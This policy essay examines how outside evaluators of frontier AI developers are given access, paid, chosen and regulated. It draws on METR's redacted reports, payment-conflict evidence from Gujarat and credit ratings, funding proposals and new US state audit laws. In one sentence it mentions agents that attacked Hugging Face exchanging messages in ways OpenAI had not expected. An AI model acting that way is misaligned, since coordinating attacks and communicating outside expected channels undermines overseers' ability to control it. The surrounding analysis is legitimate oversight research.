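A request to delay publication for a limited time is easier to defend than a redaction, because it can give OpenAI time to repair a flaw. A 30-day delay does the public little harm, but a delay that lasts until the company has replaced the model can make the finding useless.

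### A verdict without the evidence

METR's next reports on Anthropic appeared on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

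METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been blunter about Anthropic's February report, concluding in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion.

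METR also needed access to the private version of the August report to correct the impression that the public version gave. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just short of double and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

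The public therefore got something valuable but has to take much of it on trust. METR's conclusions are a public good, but other evaluators can't recheck its reasoning without the evidence, most of which isn't public. Rechecking matters particularly here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own researchers were quite unsure how to combine it.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

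Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Giving evaluators this information and letting them publish reasoned conclusions is meant to keep it secret while still holding the company accountable to the public.

Companies find it harder to keep secrets from evaluators who work on site than from those who send questions over the internet. Charnock and colleagues note that embedded evaluators may overhear conversations, see systems outside their scope and learn how engineers approach problems. Employees may also tell them things they haven't told their managers. This exposure is a risk to the company, but it is also one of the best reasons for the public to want evaluators there.

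In other respects, working on site is safer for the company. Remote evaluators need passwords and connections that attackers could exploit. On site, the developer can supply the computers, record what evaluators open and check what they take away. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the banks they inspect. Former evaluators could also carry secrets to a competitor, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before they can join one.

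Legal exposure is a separate worry. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One, a US court ordered it to hand over a consultant's report on the breach. An AI company that invites evaluators may likewise create evidence for people who sue it, a risk that competitors avoid if they invite nobody. Charnock and colleagues accept that this could discourage companies from taking part, but they think companies largely have to bear the risk, since an assessment that can't uncover wrongdoing has little value.

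One possible safeguard they mention, a clause that lets the developer withdraw before publication, is less convincing. Suppose evaluators carry out 12 assessments and find serious problems in 4. If the developers withdraw from those 4, the public will read only the 8 reassuring reports. The record as a whole would mislead even if each report were honest.

Their main recommendations would prevent this. They want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The company would have to tell the evaluator why it refused any request for access. It would also publish which recommendations it meant to adopt. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to this than Transluce's six weeks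 at OpenAI.

The hardest question is who decides what is sensitive. A company and an evaluator can agree on a narrow definition of sensitive material and still disagree about a particular paragraph. Under present agreements, the company has most of the power to settle that disagreement. A neutral reviewer, such as a retired judge, could read the full report and settle the dispute without revealing the sensitive material. The company would lose little from this review if its redactions were justified.

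Companies and evaluators disagree partly over what an assessment is for. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's evaluations and claims and to supplement its expertise "where appropriate". The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be able to examine significant incidents and the company's practices as well. A company that expects an assessment only to confirm its own work will see less need to let the evaluator look further.

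### Hiding the test from the developer

Confidentiality can also protect the evaluator. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can normally record every question an outsider asks. In a pilot with Google, the non-profit AVERI, which studies how to audit AI, used test prompts that Google could not see.

If an evaluator keeps its test questions from Google, Google can't train a later model on them, so the evaluator can use them again and compare the results. Google also can't fix only the faults that the questions expose. And an evaluator with sensitive questions, for example about biological weapons, doesn't have to reveal them to a company that may not need to know them.

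Even if an evaluator hides its prompts from the developer, the developer could supply a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells, so the evaluator also needs a way to check that the two are the same. Hiding the prompts also doesn't give the evaluator the right to publish or let it see how the developer trains and supervises its models.

Secret questions also make errors in a test harder to catch. In the physics test, experts discovered errors in their own solutions only after rechecking the answers that differed from theirs. A developer that can't see the questions can't point out such errors. After the test, the evaluator could show the developer a sample of the questions its system was marked wrong on, then retire them. This would use up a few questions but give the developer a fair chance to object and something to fix.

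### Evaluators whom nobody invited

Most evaluators have no agreement with the developer and test through an account they buy. Terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, but testing the safeguards requires such attempts. The developer's automated checks may be unable to distinguish a researcher from an attacker. Adan and colleagues note that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

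Some evaluators have lost access to an AI system after publishing embarrassing results. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), the scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film scenes. They reported that Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, and again after he opened a new account and published more. A ban stops a researcher from repeating the test on the next version, so the public may not learn whether the company has fixed the problem.

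A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two such promises to researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, one not to sue them and the other not to suspend their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop that also called for legal protection for outside evaluators.

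Attackers could claim to be researchers, so a safe harbour needs conditions. It might require researchers to leave other people's data alone and to report a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. But if the company alone judges who acted in good faith, it can still exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers, and that people who lose their accounts should be able to appeal.

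A safe harbour protects only testing that a customer can do. It doesn't oblige a developer to provide a model without safeguards, and one company's promise doesn't stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action. Even so, it would help more people than the embedded agreements do, because a university group that tests chatbots in Kiswahili, for example, is unlikely to place an evaluator inside OpenAI. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum itself asks companies to treat embedded evaluators as an addition to wider access for independent researchers.

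### Why "could not be assessed" must be an allowed finding

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This gives evaluators a clear task, but some claims will remain unresolved. Suppose a developer makes ten claims, and the evaluator confirms six but the company refuses the access needed to check the other four. A report stating only that the evaluator "found no false claims" would be accurate but would sound like a pass. To show readers how much is still unknown, the report would need to state that the evaluator confirmed six claims and could not assess four.

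If unassessed claims count as passes, a company can improve its result by refusing access to whatever it is worried about. Reporting those claims as unassessed, and naming the company that refused, reverses the incentive. For example, if four suppliers of discharge-summary software have true error rates of 3%, 6%, 9% and 12%, buyers who know only the average will assume 7.5% for each. The two best suppliers gain by letting an evaluator publish their rates. Buyers will then assume 10.5% for the other two, so the supplier with 9% also gains by publishing. Buyers can then work out that the remaining supplier's rate is 12%, even if it refuses access.

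Economists call this unravelling, and it works only if buyers know who refused. In METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026, a company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, so readers could not have drawn any conclusion from its absence. The autumn agreements are better in this respect, because Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI declined, and METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

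A claim may go unassessed for innocent reasons. A supplier may refuse to share records because they belong to patients, or the evaluator may have run out of time or lacked the right expertise. Canada's industry department, ISED, advises evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. For a claim that nobody could assess, this means giving the reason. A hospital that learns a supplier withheld its update records can ask for them before signing the contract. If the evaluator had no clinician who could judge the summaries, the hospital can have its own doctors check a sample.

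## Who should pay the evaluator, and who should choose it?

Even an evaluator with excellent access may write a lenient report if the company it assesses decides whether to hire it again. American hospitals choose and pay their accreditors, PIP chose and paid its certifier, and most commercial testing of AI works the same way. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) recorded a worry that AI auditors will serve the interests of the companies that hire them.

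### When leniency pays

An evaluator that reports a serious fault may lose the client, and one that hides the fault may be found out. Leniency pays when

q × F > c × P,

where q is the chance that an honest report loses the client, F is the future fees from that client, c is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and P is what exposure would cost the evaluator in fines, damages and lost business.

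In an invented example, an honest report would lose the client half the time, and the client is worth $4 million in future fees. Honesty therefore costs the evaluator an average of $2 million (0.5 × $4 million). Someone would expose a lenient report one time in ten, at a cost to the evaluator of $10 million, so leniency costs an average of $1 million (0.1 × $10 million). The evaluator loses less by being lenient, and any remedy has to change at least one of these two probabilities or two dollar amounts.

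| Remedy | Term it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses the evaluator | q falls | At 5%, honesty costs only $0.2 million |
| The evaluator must give up the client after another year, or may not sell it other services | F falls | With $1 million of fees left, honesty costs $0.5 million |
| Another evaluator repeats part of the work | c rises | At 25%, leniency costs $2.5 million |
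| Fines are larger, or the evaluator can lose its licence | P rises | At $25 million, leniency costs $2.5 million |

In the example, any of these changes would make honesty more profitable than dishonesty. Larger fines would do little to deter a small evaluator, though they may look like the cheapest remedy. A firm with $3 million in assets can't lose $25 million, so its expected loss is only 0.1 × $3 million, or $300,000.

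The condition leaves out professional pride, and many evaluators would write the honest report anyway. But a company that can choose its evaluator can pick a lenient one, so strict evaluators may lose business even if no evaluator ever changes a finding. The problem is worse when an evaluator has few clients. An accountant with 200 similar clients can afford to lose one, but a firm that tests only the most advanced models may have five possible clients, and losing one could cost it a fifth of its income.

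Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show what can go wrong when those being evaluated choose and pay the evaluator. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling, and as Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on them until the housing market collapsed. Until the early 1970s, investors had paid for ratings, which gave the agencies a better reason to be accurate. But that arrangement had a free-rider problem, because readers could easily pass a rating on to people who hadn't paid. This may be partly why the agencies started charging the issuers, which created a conflict of interest.

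### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment rules change what auditors report comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. Each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly, and the auditor's readings went to the state's pollution regulator.

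The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. They randomly put about half of these under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so factories could not reward or punish them.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
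- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the main air pollutant. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if the readings were invented.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the rules caused the improvement, rather than differences between auditors or their training.

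The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction that came mostly from the worst polluters. The regulator could close a factory but generally kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so the worst polluters faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. In the condition above, random assignment and central payment cut q × F to almost zero, and the repeat measurements raised c. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment in its own rules.

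### What carries over to AI

The central result probably applies to AI evaluators too, because one that depends on its client faces much the same choice as a Gujarati auditor did. But the conditions differ in several ways.

Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could all take the same measurements, but people disagree about how scarce qualified AI testers are. The commenters NTIA summarised in its 2024 report thought there were too few. An August 2026 article in Fortune argues that METR, Apollo, SecureBio and the large cybersecurity and audit firms already have much of the expertise and lack only a system that rewards independent work. Both may be right, because the skills exist but METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have only six people each. If five developers each took two teams of that size, they would need 60 people at once.

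With only three qualified bodies, a random draw would send each one back to the same developer about every third time. This matters less than it seems, because the remedy works by taking the choice away from the company, and a well-run committee could do that without a lottery. Unlike a lottery, a committee could also match evaluators to the work, so that a team specialising in biological weapons doesn't have to assess hospital discharge summaries.

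Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for factories, as long as the developer keeps the tested version available. If an evaluator falsifies 10 of 100 results and another body repeats 20 of the 100 tests, chosen at random, the second body has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the falsified results. Because AI outputs vary, one mismatch proves little, so the second body would have to run each test several times.

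But an AI evaluator can be lenient without falsifying anything. It can choose easier tasks, stop before it finds the worst failure or describe a serious weakness as an area for improvement. Repeating the same tests would only confirm its numbers. To catch this leniency, the second body needs to see the original evidence and run its own tests.

Gujarat's factories also had to be audited, whereas most AI testing is voluntary, so a developer that can't choose its evaluator may decide not to be evaluated. Honest readings reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator could act on them. An honest report on an AI model may change nothing if nobody with power over the developer has to read it.

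### Who pays now

METR says it doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and relies on donations instead. That removes fees from the calculation, but METR still needs companies to invite it. In its case, F is best read as the value of future access, which it could also lose by publishing an unwelcome report. METR has also accepted free use of models, as in its Hugging Face inquiry.

Some evaluators depend less on developers. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone at Redwood Research writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood does plenty of research that doesn't require a developer's invitation. An organisation like this can risk annoying a developer, though it may also see less of what happens inside the company.

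Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is closer to the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work that includes testing Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would fund the work directly, while saying that the money should come from pooled or government sources and that neither existed yet.

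A month later, Anthropic wrote that an independent evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this test depends on how one measures dependence. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, it would come to $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Faculty is much smaller, so the contract could matter a great deal to the people who do the testing.

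Accenture's business ties to Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fees. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, which would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture makes money by helping other companies adopt AI, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its own sales.

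Auditing had a similar conflict of interest at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, under which evaluators could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. That rule, as worded, might not cover Accenture's Claude business, which earns its money from customers other than Anthropic. A good rule would also cover any evaluator that profits from sales of the product.

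None of this shows that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient, and Anthropic can fairly reply that somebody has to pay while no common fund exists. Accenture also knows how businesses use AI in practice, which few safety organisations do. But its reports will need more checking than METR's, and readers should be told about the sales relationship in each one.

Developers also pay for testing through grants. Anthropic launched a $5 million programme for outside researchers to build tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. It says grantees will work independently and release their tests for any developer to use, so the grants would fund a public good. Researchers who have already received the money have little to fear from an unwelcome result, unless they want another grant. Anthropic also chose the topic, and it might not have chosen one that threatened its sales.

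Public grants avoid this, and both NTIA and interface, a European think tank, want governments to use them to support outside evaluators. But public money can make an evaluator dependent on the government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), for example, describes informal reporting to the White House at CAISI. A five-year grant awarded by a scientific panel would give a minister less leverage than one that comes up for renewal every year.

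### Three ways to pool the money

Companies could pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators, so that no company chooses or directly pays its own evaluator. The three main proposals differ mostly in whether companies have to take part and who runs the fund.

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund. Leading developers would each contribute about 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million to $50 million per company on investments of $19 billion to $100 billion. Five companies giving $30 million each would raise $150 million, 15 times the AP's figure for CAISI's annual budget. Philanthropists could also contribute. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

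Koivula and Tlaie base each developer's contribution to the fund on its capital spending, so that contributions grow with the industry. A developer that rents its computing power would then pay less than one that builds its own data centres, unless the fund counted rent as well. A more serious weakness is that the plan is voluntary. They want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund. A developer that dislikes its evaluator's report could stop contributing, even though it couldn't dismiss the evaluator.

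The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to companies. Industry fees would fund it, but companies could choose whether to join, and a company that expected a bad report would presumably stay out. The scheme could still work if buyers can see who has joined, because they can treat a refusal as a warning, as in the earlier example of the four suppliers.

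Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. They conclude that private auditors should do the testing and the government should oversee the auditors. This keeps political appointees away from the test results, but an administration that wanted to help or hurt a particular developer could still try to influence which auditor the clearinghouse assigned.

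In a plan published in November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies that develop or deploy AI to pay fees, on a sliding scale, into a fund for evaluating their systems. One body would decide which evaluators qualify. A fund administrator within that body, but with its own governance, would collect the fees and choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would have any say in how the administrator is run.

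The plan is the most detailed of the three on how to choose and pay an evaluator:

- Evaluators bid by submitting a plan for the work. A committee with fixed terms and conflict rules compares prices only among bids that are good enough.
- A company can object to the chosen evaluator if it can document a conflict or a missing qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
- The fund pays as the evaluator reaches agreed stages, such as delivering evidence that others can inspect. It never pays more for a favourable result, or for finding more faults.
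- The administrator doesn't see the findings, which makes it harder for anyone to tie payment to them.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and follow-up after incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto these.

The reserve would serve the same purpose as Gujarat's repeat measurements. The ban on paying more for more faults is also sensible, since an evaluator paid for each fault would have a reason to exaggerate. But the fund would pay evaluators who follow their approved plan and justify any changes, and this rule could cause problems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages in a way OpenAI hadn't expected. An evaluator who came across something similar would need to drop the plan quickly, and a fund that is strict about paperwork might discourage that.

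| | AI Assessment Fund | Federal clearinghouse | Compulsory fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies pay? | No | Only if they join | Yes |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | An independent non-profit | A federal body | A separate fund administrator |
| Can a company escape an unwelcome evaluator? | By no longer contributing | By staying out or perhaps leaving | Only with a documented objection |
| What has to exist first? | Agreement among developers | Probably an act of Congress | A new law and several new institutions |

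The compulsory fund would give companies the least power over evaluators, but it is also the furthest from being set up. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the bodies it needs don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. Their employers are involved in AI evaluation and could gain from a law that made companies pay for it.

The history of credit ratings suggests that such a law would be hard to pass. In 2010, two years after a crisis that cost investors enormous sums, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to securities so that banks could no longer choose them. The final law only required the financial regulator to study the idea first. The regulator never put it into effect, and banks still largely choose who rates their products.

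A fourth proposal would use public money for the government's classified tests. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests that the Defense Department assign the work to research centres it already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so developers couldn't pay them. The NSA now helps set the tests and also decides which models meet the threshold. The research centres would serve as an outside assessor between those two steps.

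The memo estimates a running cost of $20 million to $50 million a year for perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations, or roughly $1.5 million each. It calls its staffing figures hypothetical. The plan handles the payment conflict well, but the reports would be classified, so a hospital or a bank would learn nothing from them.

### What the precedents support

Kalkar and colleagues use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator of company auditors, as a model for collecting money. By law, listed companies and brokers must pay the board a fee, and it can take legal action against those that don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. This shows that a compulsory levy can pay for independent oversight over many years. But the levy pays only for supervising the auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the board is not a precedent for letting a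 fund assign auditors.

The Health Effects Institute is a better model for keeping funders from influencing findings. It studies the health effects of air pollution, and its funding comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the funders and of each other. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that largely confirmed two major studies linking air pollution to earlier death, which industry groups had challenged. The two sponsors usually want different things from the science, so neither can easily accuse the institute of working for the other. A fund supported by both developers and hospitals might have the same advantage.

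Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about removing posts, gets its money from a trust. Meta put in $130 million for the first six years and can't take it back. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone ends one. This protects a member who rules against Meta. But when the money runs low, the board needs Meta to add more, as Meta has done so far. An AI developer could set up a similar trust for its evaluators without waiting for a law, though their independence would weaken as each new payment approached.

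Compulsory fees can also give an industry influence when they come up for renewal. US drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and they can't take a drug to a more lenient reviewer. But Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. A fund for AI evaluation would be less exposed to this influence if its fees continued until Congress changed them.

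A group of buyers wouldn't need any of these institutions. The 20 hospitals in the earlier example could choose an evaluator themselves and pay $15,000 each for a $300,000 evaluation of their discharge-summary software. Or their contracts could require the supplier to pay the group for the evaluation, with the group still choosing the evaluator. The supplier would probably raise its price to cover this, but the hospitals would still be better off because the evaluator's next job would depend on customers who want accurate results.

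### Conflicts that money rules miss

Even a perfect fund for paying evaluators would not remove every influence on them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks that METR might have to withdraw altogether under similar rules.

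METR's record makes that conclusion look too strong. METR disclosed the ties and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. Still, nobody can know what an evaluator with fewer ties would have written. Friendship is also more likely to affect small choices, such as whether to give a company the benefit of the doubt, than a report's main conclusion. METR could assign the staff with the closest ties to a company to assess other companies instead, although in a field this small they may have friends there too.

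Careers create similar ties. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes a meeting for congressional staff on the market for AI assurance, where two of the three panellists had moved between the roles that independence rules try to separate. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, had led policy research at OpenAI, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce had led policy at the US AI Safety Institute. People with such backgrounds know where to look for problems, and a former employee may also be harsher on an old employer than a stranger.

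Shares are easier to regulate. Kalkar and colleagues would bar anyone from evaluating a company if they or a close relative directly own shares in it. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many skilled testers come from AI companies and often can't sell their shares for some time after leaving. The rule would therefore stop some of the best-qualified people from evaluating the company they know best, which seems acceptable. It should also cover shares in competitors, because an evaluator who owned part of OpenAI would gain if a harsh report damaged Anthropic.

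A shared outlook is harder to deal with, because the evaluator may not see it as a conflict of interest. Many people who test advanced models joined the field because they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, and many staff at the leading developers share that fear. The two groups can disagree sharply about whether a model is dangerous and still agree that testing for hacking and biological weapons matters most. Neither group may think to test how a model handles loan decisions or patients who speak little English. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public.

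Kalkar and colleagues leave political and ideological conflicts of interest as an open problem. They argue that financial interests can be declared, but political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. They suggest that evaluators state their value judgements openly and keep records linking each finding to its evidence, so that someone with different views can challenge the finding.

Pooling the money could make this problem worse. If one administrator chooses every evaluator, its idea of what matters will shape every assessment. Today, a foundation that cares about discrimination can fund tests for it even if no developer wants them. To keep that possible, a common fund should probably reserve some of its money for work that outsiders propose, or have several committees with different members award the money.

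Donors can have a similar influence without asking for anything. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, refuses donations from corporations, including AI developers, and relies on philanthropists. An evaluator that did the same wouldn't depend on AI companies for money, though a donor whose fortune consists of AI shares would still create a financial conflict of interest. And if one foundation supplied 60% of the evaluator's budget, the staff would know which topics that foundation cared about, and they could lose their jobs if the foundation changed its priorities. If no donor gave more than a fifth of the budget, losing any one of them would hurt the evaluator but wouldn't close it.

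Readers can allow for these influences only if they know about them. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. Disclosing these influences would take only a few lines. Each report should say who paid for the work, who chose the evaluator, which donors provide most of its budget, where its staff worked before, and whether they own shares in the company or its competitors.

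## Who checks the evaluators, and what does the law require?

An evaluator can disclose every donor and shareholding and still be bad at testing AI. Most customers rely on an outside evaluator because they can't test the systems themselves, so they may not notice poor testing. Several US states passed laws in 2026 that address parts of this problem, but the main provisions take effect between late 2027 and 2029.

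A law can license evaluators, require companies to have their AI evaluated, or require someone to publish the results. A state could license evaluators without requiring companies to hire them, or require audits but let companies keep the results private. None of the five state measures below does all three.

| Measure | Licenses evaluators? | Requires evaluation? | Requires publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
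| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, every year from 2028, for the largest developers | Yes, a summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Yes, but evaluators can work without the licence | No | Only of the licensing criteria |
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration from 2029 | No | Only of the register |
| Connecticut's pilot | Yes, up to five | No | Unclear |
| Virginia's study | Under study | No | No |

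### Illinois orders an audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Earlier laws mostly required publication. For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes large developers publish a safety framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts such laws, which rely on what developers report about themselves, with the new requirement for outside audits.

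The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits start a year later. By then each company must have published a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, publishes the required report with each new model and has adequate internal controls.

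The auditor doesn't have to test any models. It could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised in its framework without checking whether the tests were any good. The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for AI safety.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules stop a company from paying extra for a good report, but it can still replace a strict auditor the following year. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill even though it lets developers do both.

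Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. The audit provisions do not clearly entitle them to the full report, but another clause exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests, which suggests that they may sometimes hold them.

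The act also starts a small public record of failures. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and from 2029 the state will produce an anonymised yearly report on them. But the definition covers only extreme events, such as a death caused by losing control of a model, so it would exclude a case where a model invented a symptom in a patient's notes.

### California, Connecticut and Virginia

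California's governor signed two laws on evaluators on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems against stated criteria. The Government Operations Agency must set the criteria by 1 January 2028. This deadline applies to the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for evaluators to obtain the designation.

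The agency must consider an applicant's methods, technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, on grounds that include misleading reports, poor records and security lapses. No company has to hire an IVO, but one may choose to because, in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to publish what it found about any AI system.

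The companion law is compulsory but requires less of evaluators. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors must supply information and pay a fee, but the official summary mentions no test of competence. Anyone can report misconduct, and an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

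AB 1405 also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The final law is therefore closer to the AEF-1 checklist, which Bak-Coleman criticised for covering only people who hold both jobs at once.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot licensing scheme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Each applicant lists the harms it means to prevent, proposes how much risk is acceptable and explains how it will measure that risk. The applicant therefore drafts the standards and the state decides whether to approve the application, although Kalkar and colleagues describe the standards as set by the state. The department will need staff who can tell when a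 proposed standard is too easy to meet.

The act has an unusually good rule for removing evaluators, because even an honest evaluator can lose its approval for poor work. The commissioner may withdraw approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the evaluator's programme was meant to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the evaluator's methods.

A company that passes can use the verification as evidence if someone sues it for injury or property damage, but only for harms that the verification covered. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the evaluator or failed to make a required correction. IVOs must require companies to take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public", but the act doesn't specify which results anyone has to publish. The department has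 to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, at most 15 months after the pilot starts, so there may be few verified models to judge it by.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) required a legislative commission to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, what it would cost and whether anyone can measure the risks reliably. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026 but doesn't appear to have been published.

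### Federal plans and EU rules

No US federal law requires outside evaluation of advanced models. The nearest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

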